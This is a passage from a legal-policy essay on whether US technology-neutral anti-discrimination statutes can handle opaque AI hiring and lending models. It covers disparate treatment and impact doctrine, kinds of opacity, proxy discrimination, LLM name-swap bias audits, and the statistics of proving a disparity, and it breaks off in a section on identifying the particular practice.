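# Is technology-neutral discrimination law enough when model decisions resist explanation?

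## The claim that existing law covers AI

In the United States, a small group of civil rights statutes forbids discrimination in hiring, housing, lending and programmes that take federal money. Congress passed them between 1964 and 1974, and none mentions software. They are technology-neutral, meaning they forbid a kind of conduct, or a result, whatever tool produces it. An employer that rejects women because of their sex breaks the same law whether it uses a foreman, a written test or a computer to do so.

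Employers, lenders and landlords now leave much of the sorting of applicants to machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in records of past cases and use them to score new ones. A lender's model might learn from old loans which kinds of borrower repaid. Nobody writes the rules such a model applies, and with the more complex models, not even the developer can say why one applicant scored above another. This lack of an available explanation is usually called opacity, whether it results from secrecy, complexity or a logic that no person would have thought of.

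Many regulators and scholars think discrimination statutes already cover AI, since the statutes can prohibit a practice for its effects on people, regardless of how it works internally. They think the problem that decisions without statable reasons seem to pose for the law is overstated, even though discrimination lawsuits have always been largely arguments about reasons.

### What the regulators claimed

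The best-known version of this claim dates from April 2023, when the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. They declared that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in the agency's press release: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Nine agencies repeated the pledge the following year, Bloomberg Law reported. The CFPB had already given lenders more specific guidance in a 2022 circular, telling them that they could not excuse a violation by claiming that their technology was "too complex, opaque, or new".

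The four agencies disclaimed any legal effect in a footnote to their statement. They also listed opacity among the sources of unlawful discrimination, since even a system's developer may be unable to see how it works and so may find it hard to know whether it is fair. The agencies asserted that the law applied to such systems, but did not claim that anyone could detect violations.

Little of this guidance survived the change of administration. The EEOC took down its AI pages, including joint statements, in January 2025, and the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that they were still missing in March 2026. The CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the National Law Review article points out that such guidance explains duties and does not create them, and the statutes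 themselves did not change. The law firm Husch Blackwell likewise tells employers in *AI and Workplace Discrimination* that federal employment law still applies in full to AI-driven hiring. That advice has some credibility because a firm that represents employers has no obvious motive to exaggerate their legal exposure.

Charlotte Burrows, who signed the 2023 statement as chair of the EEOC, still defends the claim. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the Civil Rights Act's one question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that this question suits a machine that scores résumés as well as it suited the tests of the 1960s. But she grants that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain, and she calls the law "not a complete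 answer" to badly designed AI.

### Treatment and impact

The claim leans heavily on one of the two legal theories of discrimination, and it would be far weaker without it.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. In general the plaintiff has to prove intent, though not malice. Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* (2024), by the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains, gives an open example, a landlord who advertises that families with children need not apply, and a hidden one, an employer who takes applications from everybody but hires only white people. Software can also be used to discriminate in this way. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that the company deliberately used its advertising tools to sort users by race, sex and other traits and let advertisers target housing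 adverts by those traits.

Under disparate impact law, a defendant is liable, even without intent to discriminate, for a neutral practice that disproportionately burdens a protected group and that the defendant cannot adequately justify. Bains's example is a warehouse that hires only people who can lift 50 pounds. The rule applies to everyone and nobody adopted it to keep women out, but it excludes far more women than men. The employer answers that staff move heavy boxes all day. If the applicant then shows that most of the boxes weigh under 25 pounds, or that machines can lift the heavy ones, the rule is unlawful.

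A discrimination claim based on effects suits opaque models because a court can compare how often a model accepted men and women without knowing how the model works. The plaintiff does not have to prove intent, which would be difficult because a model has no intentions and its makers usually had no wish to discriminate. But in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection prohibits only intentional discrimination, so a plaintiff who wants to argue from effects needs a statute that allows it.

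### How the impact theory got its present shape

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that governs employment. Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required high-school diplomas and minimum scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs, which excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers. A unanimous Court held that Title VII forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless they are demonstrably related to successful job performance. Good faith would not excuse the company. Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Court added that even a job-related test can violate Title VII if the plaintiff shows that another selection method would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect.

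The Court then retreated in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries where nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled jobs and white workers held most of the skilled ones. The majority held that the employer had only a burden of production, meaning it had to offer some evidence of a business justification. The workers bore the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the court, throughout the case. The majority also suggested that any alternative the workers proposed had to be equally effective for the employer, taking cost into account.

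Congress undid most of *Wards Cove* in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time and required the employer to persuade the court that a challenged practice was justified. That requirement may be the statute's most important provision for opaque models. Under *Wards Cove*, an employer could have offered a vendor's accuracy figures as evidence and left the rejected applicant to prove that a model nobody understands was not justified.

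Congress was less decisive about alternatives. Instead of defining the standard, it referred courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. Pauline Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, observes that people already disagreed about the standard before then, so the Act did not settle it.

The last of these cases, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), extended the theory to housing. A Dallas non-profit complained that the state was steering tax credits for low-income housing towards Black inner-city districts and away from white suburbs. The Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. It also told lower courts to require a firm causal link between the policy and the disparity, and to leave defendants room to pursue valid interests.

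### The three steps, and who carries each

The 1991 Act placed the framework in section 703(k) of Title VII, which lawyers cite as 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k). To "demonstrate" something under that section is to carry both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. The case then runs like this:

1. The plaintiff must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This is the prima facie case, the showing that obliges the defendant to justify itself. If the parts of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the plaintiff may attack the process as a whole.
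2. The employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An employer who cannot do so loses.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by demonstrating a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), another practice that serves the employer's legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt. Whether that allocation makes sense when only the defendant can build and test other models is a matter of dispute.

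Fair housing cases follow the same sequence, but the second step is less strict. The defendant has to show that its policy is necessary to achieve a valid interest.

The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The plaintiff loses if the court cannot tell whether the practice caused the disparity, and the employer loses if the court cannot tell whether the practice is job related. A model that nobody can explain should therefore hurt the plaintiff at the first and third steps and the employer at the second. Scholars who otherwise agree make opposite predictions about black-box cases, largely because they focus on different steps or expect different things of judges at the second.

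### The scholars' disagreement

Early writing on whether existing law covers AI was pessimistic. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, starts from the defence of business necessity. Courts, and the EEOC's guidelines on employment tests, accept a practice when its results predict job performance. Data mining searches for predictive correlations, so a competently built model meets that standard. If the plaintiff has no practical way to show that the model's correlations are spurious, they argue, Title VII "would appear to bless its use", even where those correlations result from past prejudice.

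Kim accepts most of that diagnosis but rejects the conclusion, calling current doctrine a "poor fit". She argues that if "job related" means "statistically correlated with something about the job", then asking whether a data-mined model is job related is a tautology, because the model was built by finding such correlations. The doctrine developed around written tests, whose designers began with a theory of some aptitude and then tried to measure it. Data models have no theory behind them, and often no rationale that an employer could state.

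Section 703(a)(2) of Title VII makes it unlawful to "classify" workers in any way that would tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race, sex or another listed trait, and these models sort people into classes. On Kim's reading, an employer whose model produces biased results would have to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and that its data are accurate and representative. Kim therefore believes that the 1964 text is adequate but the case law built on it is not. Her reading is a proposal that judges are free to reject. She also doubts that lawsuits alone are enough, because the harm is spread thinly over many people, suing is expensive, and a strict rule might discourage employers from looking for disparities.

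Michael Selmi, in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law* (2021), also defends the case law. He argues that human interviewers, loan officers and judges discriminate a great deal, and that critics who worry about algorithms are oddly nostalgic for the discretion that did so much of the harm. His legal argument depends on separating algorithms that people could follow if they had the time, such as mortgage underwriting systems, from true black boxes. He says the first kind raise nothing new, because courts have handled complicated statistics for decades. He was reassured that black boxes were a relatively small share of the algorithms then in use. That is much less reassuring now, because by 2024, according to Brookings, the developers of the leading large language models did not understand exactly how their systems produced answers.

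Selmi's argument about black boxes therefore matters most here, and it is stronger than his critics might expect. At the first step he sees no difficulty, because an inscrutable process is a clear case of one that cannot be separated for analysis, so the plaintiff may challenge the whole algorithm. At the second step he thinks opacity hurts the defendant. Courts have never treated correlation as enough; in *Albemarle* the Supreme Court rejected an employer's study of its tests although several of the correlations were statistically significant. Judges want to know what separates the people selected from the people turned away, and whether the difference matters for the job. A lender with an inscrutable model can say only that the model works because its makers designed it to work, which Selmi calls "a plea to trust us". In his view, the pessimists' case "turns primarily on a single assumption",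 that a court would accept that plea.

This is the central question, and Selmi is less firm on it than his thesis suggests. A few paragraphs before dismissing the plea, he writes that an employer whose algorithm correlates significantly with a valid measure of performance has probably satisfied the second step under Title VII. But he assumes that the employer can identify the quality that distinguishes the two groups. With an opaque model, that assumption fails, leaving roughly the case Barocas and Selbst had in mind, a strong correlation with no explanation. Neither side can settle the question from the precedents it relies on, most of which are about written examinations, often for police officers and firefighters.

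Selmi and Kim also disagree less than the words "adequate" and "poor fit" suggest. Kim builds part of her case on an earlier article in which Selmi found that plaintiffs had rarely won disparate impact cases outside the doctrine's original settings of written tests and seniority systems. In 2021 Selmi repeats that such claims are hard to win and allows that existing law may prove "an imperfect fit". The law is adequate in his sense if challenging an algorithm under it is about as hard as challenging anything else.

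### Which statutes, and who may use them

Even a perfect doctrine helps only people covered by a statute. The table lists the five most relevant statutes. An asterisk marks an entry that was in dispute in December 2026.

| Statute | What it covers | Does it reach disparate impact? | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employment: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, by *Griggs* and the 1991 Act* | Workers and applicants, after filing a charge with the EEOC; the EEOC; the Justice Department against state and local governments |
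| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (1967) | Employment: people aged 40 and over | Yes, but the employer need only show a reasonable factor other than age; whether job applicants can use the theory divides the courts* | Workers and applicants, after filing a charge; the EEOC |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Sale, rental and financing of homes: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, families with children | Yes, by *Inclusive Communities*, five votes to four | Anyone injured; the federal housing department and the Justice Department |
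| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Lending: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance | Regulators long read it into the Act; the CFPB has moved to take it out of its rules* | Credit applicants; the CFPB, other financial regulators and the Justice Department |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Programmes that receive federal money: race, colour, national origin | Only through agencies' regulations; the Justice Department repealed its own in December 2025* | For disparate impact, the federal government alone; private plaintiffs must prove intent |

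Title VII has an asterisk because the validity of the 1991 Act's provision is disputed, although its text is very clear. Burrows was writing partly to rebut a Justice Department opinion that the provision pushes employers into favouring some groups over others.

Who may sue under discrimination law matters more than it did in 2023, because the EEOC has backed away from disparate impact cases. As Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* stresses, workers can still bring these cases in federal court, and many state and local laws give them another way to sue. But private plaintiffs lack an agency's budget and its power to demand records before a suit begins, and they need both more when the model is opaque.

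### Four meanings of "enough"

People who say that existing law is enough, and people who deny it, are often answering different questions. Four need separating.

The claim that existing discrimination law applies to AI is strong. The statutes contain no exception for software, and courts have begun to act accordingly. In 2024 a federal court in California refused to dismiss a suit by Derek Mobley, a job applicant who says that screening software made by Workday repeatedly rejected him because of his race, age and disability. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, argues that the older law "begins to fray" when applied to AI, but it focuses more on proof and justification than on whether the law applies. The law does have gaps in coverage, but they affect human decisions too. Brookings notes that no free-standing federal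 statute forbids disparate impact in health care, criminal justice or the sale of ordinary goods and services.

Violations can be hard for the people affected to detect. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, not the rates at which the model accepts other people. One widely used hospital algorithm understated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending on care as a measure of illness, and less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Researchers with the data to compare the two groups discovered this in 2019, but a patient could hardly have worked it out from her own treatment.

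Whether a plaintiff can prove the violation in court depends on who bears the burden of proof at each of the three steps, and on how much a judge will demand of a defendant who has good statistics but cannot explain the model's decisions. It also depends on whether the plaintiff can get access to the model and the data.

Technology-neutral law is only as durable as the political support for it, and that support has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon disparate impact liability as far as they could. Bains responds in *When Machines Discriminate* that disparate impact liability "remains the law". It is still in the statutes, but Congress could amend them or the Supreme Court could read them differently.

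## What opacity hides, and why intent is hard to prove

A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination will want to know why the model turned her down. She may not find out because the company refuses to tell her, because she cannot understand its explanation, or because the company does not know either. People call all three opacity, but they cause trouble at different points in a lawsuit, and some cause far less trouble than others.

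### The kinds of opacity

Discussions of opacity often start with a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell. According to the summary in Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), she distinguished opacity due to deliberate concealment, technical illiteracy, and a deeper mismatch between how people and algorithms make sense of the world. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapted her scheme and split the last category in two.

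Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. A company may hide how its model works, or that it uses one at all. Google keeps its ranking method secret partly so that competitors cannot copy it and partly so that websites cannot game it, and an employer or its software vendor can give the same reasons. Secrecy affects whether people sue and what evidence they have when they do, but it doesn't change what they must prove, because a judge can order a company to hand over what it is hiding. Selbst and Barocas add that none of this is unique to machine learning, since people can also keep the basis of their own decisions secret.

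Most applicants and judges cannot understand source code even after it is disclosed, so the plaintiff has to hire someone who can. This makes every step of the case more expensive but does not change what either side must prove.

Even experts with full access to a model can find it inscrutable. Selbst and Barocas use the word for rules "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Their rough test is whether a person could run the model in her head and predict its answer. That is easy if each year of experience adds two points to an applicant's score. It is harder if later years add more or less than earlier ones (the model is not linear), if extra experience sometimes lowers the score (it is not monotonic), or if the score jumps at some arbitrary point (it is not continuous). It is practically impossible with thousands of such variables that depend on one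 another. Inscrutability is the greatest obstacle for claims of disparate treatment, which depend on the reason for the decision. It matters little at the first step of a disparate impact claim, where the plaintiff counts acceptances and rejections.

People can also follow a model's rule without being able to explain why it works. Selbst and Barocas call this nonintuitiveness and borrow an example from the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. In a disparate impact case, this becomes a problem when the court considers business necessity and has to decide whether an unexplained correlation makes a practice job related.

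Nonintuitiveness also undermines an old way of proving intent. A manager who gives a bizarre reason for rejecting someone invites suspicion that the reason is a pretext, made up to hide the real one. But when a model rejects someone for a bizarre reason, that reason is probably the real one, because companies value these models for finding patterns that people would miss.

### Whose intent?

Courts developed the law of disparate treatment for people, who have motives and leave evidence of them. A plaintiff's lawyer can question a manager under oath and read her emails. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) points out that when software makes the decision, a court has to look for the intent of whoever designed or used it. With older software, courts could sometimes find it because the instructions showed the purpose. For example, a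 program written to break into computer systems is good evidence of what its author wanted.

His best real example is *United States v. Coscia*, the prosecution of a trader whose software placed large orders and cancelled them before anyone could fill them. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy", and the conviction rested on that testimony.

Machine learning makes a program's behaviour poor evidence of what its developer intended. The developer gives the training process a set of records and a goal, such as predicting which recruits will stay for two years. The resulting model may reach that goal in ways the developer neither chose nor foresaw.

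Bathaee illustrates the difficulty of proving intent with a judge who relies on a model built from past sentences. If racial bias affected those sentences, and zip codes track race, the model may give the zip code enormous weight. Neither the judge nor the model has any intent to discriminate, so a defendant who can show only the disparity loses under *Washington v. Davis*. Partial access to the model's workings might not help him. Bathaee distinguishes "weak" black boxes, where an investigator can rank the inputs by importance, from "strong" ones, where nobody can, though he admits that both are idealisations. But a zip code near the top of the ranking would not prove that anyone meant to discriminate by race. It would be equally consistent with a system that treats poor people in general more harshly.

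Banks, Charles and colleagues, in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" for the development and use of AI. That seems slightly too strong, because evidence of intent can survive outside the model, in the instructions to a vendor, the choice of training data, or an email asking for fewer older applicants. But opacity prevents a plaintiff from inferring a person's intent from the model's behaviour. Ordinarily, that inference is all the plaintiff has, because nobody wrote anything incriminating.

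Showing that an employer knew of a model's effects will not usually prove intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a challenge to a hiring preference for veterans that overwhelmingly benefited men, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but its reasoning also creates difficulties for plaintiffs suing under the statutes. An employer that learns its model disproportionately rejects Black applicants, but keeps it because it predicts well, is probably safe from a disparate treatment claim, though not from a disparate impact claim.

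In 2022, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English tutors, alleging that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the complaint, one rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. Kim and Eisler (2026) note in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that the company settled for $365,000 under a consent decree of September 2023.

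That was automated discrimination, but the rule was plain to anyone who looked. According to the EEOC, a person had chosen the ages and put them into the software, so the agency needed no theory of how a machine could have a motive. The case is good evidence that using a computer is no defence, but it does little to show that disparate treatment law can cope with a model whose rules nobody wrote.

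### A model that has race, and a model that rebuilds it

Software is more likely to discriminate through a proxy, an input or combination of inputs that carries information about a protected trait, than through an explicit rule about race, which few employers would write. Banks and colleagues use "proxy discrimination" for the tendency of an AI system to effectively recreate racial categories by relying on characteristics associated with race. In their example, a lender's model is never given race but learns that people who shop at certain retailers, hold accounts at certain banks or live in certain census tracts default more often. These facts are predictive partly because of what they reveal about race.

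Under this definition, proxy discrimination does not require an intent to harm. A bank manager who refuses loans in a Black neighbourhood because he does not want Black borrowers also uses a proxy, but he discriminates intentionally, and the only difficulty is proving that intent.

If an employer gives a hiring model each applicant's race and the model scores Black applicants lower because of it, the employer has probably committed disparate treatment, whatever its motives. The Supreme Court held in *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991) that a policy that openly treats women differently is intentional discrimination even if the employer means well. The employer in that case, a battery maker, had barred fertile women from jobs that involved exposure to lead.

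Even when a model receives an applicant's race, opacity makes it hard to prove that race affected the decision, because the model can ignore race or give it different weight in different settings. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) audited language models playing recruiters and job-seekers. Rewording the job advert changed the models' racial and gender bias, and the effect seemed to operate through the demographic label the researchers put in the prompt. So a plaintiff could prove that the employer gave the model her race and still have to show that it counted against her for that particular job.

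Bathaee quotes Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who argue that a government algorithm with protected traits among its variables will rarely face the strictest judicial review unless someone explicitly shows discriminatory intent or animus. That view has been hard to defend since 2023, when the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, even though race was one factor among many and the universities said they were using it to help.

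Removing the race field may achieve less than the employer hopes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study in which nine open-weight models picked up demographic identity from the prose of anonymised résumés, and another in which models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. An applicant whose score falls because her prose suggests she is Black is no better off than if the employer had recorded her race.

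Legally, however, she is much worse off. Banks and colleagues think courts would probably not call this a racial classification, because the Supreme Court defines the term formally. They point to *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), in which a prosecutor removed Latino jurors because, he said, he doubted they would accept the official interpreter's version of Spanish testimony. The Court treated that reason as race-neutral. Justice O'Connor wrote that a reason falls outside the Equal Protection Clause unless it is based on race, "no matter how closely tied or significantly correlated to race" it may be.

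A reasonable reply is that a lender that paid an investigator to guess each borrower's race, and then acted on the guesses, could hardly defend itself by saying it had never asked. The borrower is in the same position if a model estimates race accurately and that estimate strongly affects the score. But the lender wanted the guesses, while an employer using a model with no race field may not know that the model is estimating race. Unless courts come to accept a race-related feature inside a model as evidence of classification, the applicant will have to sue over the model's effects.

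### When only the name changes

Language models can be tested more directly, because a researcher can vary an applicant's apparent race while holding the qualifications steady. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 give scores from 0 to 100 to about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the work history, education and skills at random from real-world distributions, and gave each résumé a name that signalled race and sex. Because names and qualifications were paired at random, a difference in average scores between groups should come from the names.

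| Group | Average score, compared with white men | Chance of scoring at least 80, compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.379 higher | 1.7 percentage points higher |
| White women | 0.223 higher | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Black men | 0.303 lower | 1.4 percentage points lower |

About 35% of all the résumés reached 80. The average gap was only a third of a point out of 100, but GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so some Black men probably lost five points while most lost none. A comparison by race alone would nearly have missed this, because the higher scores of Black women offset the lower scores of Black men. Black candidates as a group scored only 0.074 points below white ones.

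By the time the study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, it covered five models. The researchers' VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower ones.

There is a good argument that a result like this proves the model treated people worse "because of" race, in the words of Title VII. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that the statute's usual test of causation is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes, which is nearly what the experiment did. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Court said that a plaintiff can sometimes establish a discriminatory motive from "the mere fact of differences in treatment".

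An and colleagues measured averages by randomising names across different résumés. They did not score the same résumé under two names, so their design cannot identify any particular applicant who lost out. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, came closer to an individual case. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical apart from the name, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview for each profile. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443.

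The difference of 510 pairs, 2.12% of the total, is strong evidence of racial bias but weaker evidence that race changed the result for any one Black applicant among the 953. The 443 pairs that went the other way suggest that changing a name can change the answer for reasons that have little to do with race. Some of the 953 would presumably also have flipped between two white-sounding names, so a careful plaintiff would test that too. Names can also suggest class and age, so the employer's expert will argue that the model was responding to one of those.

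The harder objection is that disparate treatment generally requires intent, while the *Bostock* test identifies only a cause. An employer that had no idea its tool responded to names has a reasonable defence, though the precedents do not settle whether it would succeed. The position should be different for an employer that keeps using its system after seeing a name-swap audit show this effect. *Feeney* protects someone who adopts a neutral rule despite its side effects, but this employer knows that race itself, or something very close to it, is changing who gets an interview. Its conduct looks more like the open policy in *Johnson Controls*.

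### Is a machine easier to test than a manager?

Experiments like these are the basis of a much more optimistic view of opacity. Yunsieg Kim (not Pauline Kim, who called the doctrine a poor fit) and Eisler disagree with scholars who think algorithms defeat civil rights law. They argue that disparate impact law, because it looks at effects, should work better on algorithms than on the people it was designed for. Human thought is "the original black box", they say, and the law exists because nobody could see inside it. Algorithms, by contrast, are consistent, replicable and "flat", and they argue that each of these properties removes a problem that has long troubled claims against human decision-makers. They blame the shortage of successful cases on missing information, not on the doctrine.

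Kim and Eisler are right about human judgement as far as disparate impact goes. A manager may not know why she preferred one candidate, and nobody can rerun her decision with the names changed. The comparison is less favourable to machines for disparate treatment because, as Bathaee stresses, people can at least answer questions about their reasons and leave documents behind. This limits the scope of Kim and Eisler's argument but doesn't undermine it, since they defend only disparate impact.

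Kim and Eisler call an algorithm consistent if it applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to every input. Language models normally include some randomness and can answer the same question differently each time. Kim and Eisler reply that the answers come from a fixed distribution, so the pattern across many applicants stays stable even when individual results vary. That is plausible, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They describe An and colleagues' work as 500 rounds of evaluating 361,000 résumés. In the 2024 version of the study, however, An and colleagues repeated the statistical analysis 500 times, each time on a random fifth of the scores. This rules out a few odd résumés as the cause of the gap, but it doesn't show whether the model would give the same scores a second time.

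A stable average also does little to help an individual plaintiff, who may be unable to show that the same model would have rejected her on another run. And a model can respond very consistently to something irrelevant. *Fragile preferences* reports experiments in which language models chose between two candidates. GPT-4o-mini picked the woman 54.8% of the time when the researchers set its randomness to zero. It picked whichever candidate was in the favoured position on the page 92.8% of the time, even when the two differed in gender. This position effect averages out if an employer shuffles the order, but it may not if the order follows something like the date of application.

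Kim and Eisler's strongest point is replicability, since anyone who has the system can rerun it with altered inputs and measure the difference. But each test covers only one version of one model with one set of instructions, and small changes to any of these greatly affect the result. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023 favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini from 2026 showed no significant gap. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white-sounding names. Title VII protects white applicants as well as Black ones, so a vendor's update could change who has a claim. Someone whom a 2023 model rejected needs that same model for her test, and she can't run the test if nobody has kept a copy.

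Researchers also disagree about models from the same period. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect that developers' attempts to correct bias are responsible. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) found significant discrimination in some simulated screening systems, especially against Black men.

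Audits of the same model version can still disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two audits of the same release of ChatGPT 3.5. In one, the auditors found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening. In the other, they found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that when Vohra and Ravikiran repeated the name test across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction. Asking the models to rank applicants rather than rate them made about as much difference as the demographic cues did.

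This does not refute Kim and Eisler, since a plaintiff who can test the employer's actual system and prompt has better evidence than any manager could provide. But it means that an audit of a general-purpose chatbot is weak evidence about a particular employer's tool, and that a defendant's expert can probably find some prompt under which the gap disappears.

Flatness is the most unusual of the three properties. Kim and Eisler accept that a neural network with billions of parameters is complicated, but they contrast it with a manager, whose prejudices, habits, moods and workplace culture all influence the same decision. An algorithm is "one model, one set of inputs, one set of weights, and one output". It has no competing motives to disentangle. This is true, but it supports their argument less than they want, because a single model can still contain opposing biases. The single models An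 and colleagues studied gave Black women a bonus and Black men a penalty, and the two almost cancelled out.

The description also fits a model better than it fits a hiring process. The employer typically writes the advert, sets the instructions and picks the cut-off score, and the job-advert experiments suggest that wording alone can change the size of the bias. Two employers could therefore get different disparities from the same software.

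Recruiters who see the scores can also affect the outcome. If they reject everyone below 80 without looking, the process is about as flat as Kim and Eisler say. If they rescue some low scorers and drop some high ones, the manager's judgement returns at the end of the process, with all the problems the machine was supposed to avoid. Banks and colleagues expect human and machine decisions to become so mixed that separating them will be difficult, perhaps impossible. The two effects can be measured separately if the employer records both the score and what the recruiter did with it. If it keeps only the final decision, a plaintiff may find a disparity but be unable to tell whether the model or the recruiter caused it.

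## Proving a disparity and naming the practice that caused it

A plaintiff who sues over a model's effects begins by counting how many applicants from each group passed the model's screening. She needs to know each applicant's group and result, but not how the model produced that result. Courts treat written exams the same way. A plaintiff can show that an exam fails more women than men without explaining why candidates missed particular questions.

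### What the numbers prove

Suppose a hiring model screens 3,000 people. It advances 600 of the 2,000 white applicants (30%) and 210 of the 1,000 Black applicants (21%). The impact ratio, the lower selection rate divided by the higher, is 0.70. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and the ratio does not reflect how many people the employer screened.

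To check whether luck could explain the gap, a statistician asks what would happen if both groups really had the same chance. The model advanced 27% of applicants overall, so about 270 of the Black applicants should have got through. Only 210 did. Chance would typically move that number by 11 or 12 either way (one standard deviation), and the shortfall of 60 is about 5.2 times as large. The two-proportion formula gives the same figure:

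z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √[0.27 × 0.73 × (1/2,000 + 1/1,000)] ≈ 5.2

Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in six million tries. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a suspect explanation.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.61 to just above 0.80. So the employer's expert would have to concede the gap is real, but could still say the data don't quite rule out a ratio at the four-fifths threshold.

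The two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions. With a tenth as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio is still 0.70 but z falls to about 1.7, a result many courts would attribute to chance. With a million applicants in each group and selection rates of 30% and 29.5%, z is about 7.7 and the ratio is 0.98. A large vendor's records will often resemble the second case, where the gap is clearly not due to chance but may be too small to matter.

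Even a large, significant gap may not come from the model treating the groups differently. Suppose the same 3,000 people had applied for two different jobs:

| | White applicants | White applicants advanced | Black applicants | Black applicants advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 1,400 | 504 (36%) | 250 | 90 (36%) |
| Job B | 600 | 96 (16%) | 750 | 120 (16%) |
| Both jobs | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 1,000 | 210 (21%) |

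The model advances the same share of both groups within each job. The overall gap appears only because three quarters of the Black applicants applied for the job that was harder to get. A careful expert would compare applicants within each job, combine the results, and find no disparity.

Employers can take this kind of adjustment too far. If the defence expert compares only applicants who match on every input the model uses, any model will look fair, because the comparison removes the effect the plaintiff is challenging. The two sides' experts will dispute which adjustments are legitimate, and knowing the model's inputs would help to settle that. Opacity can therefore affect the quality of the evidence at the first step, but it does not change what the plaintiff has to prove.

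The bare figures also don't show whether the rejected applicants met the job's basic requirements, or whether the model or some other part of the hiring process caused the gap. The law has a rule for the second question.

### One practice or several

Title VII requires the plaintiff to show that a "particular employment practice" causes the disparity. She can't point to an unbalanced workforce and leave the employer to identify the cause.

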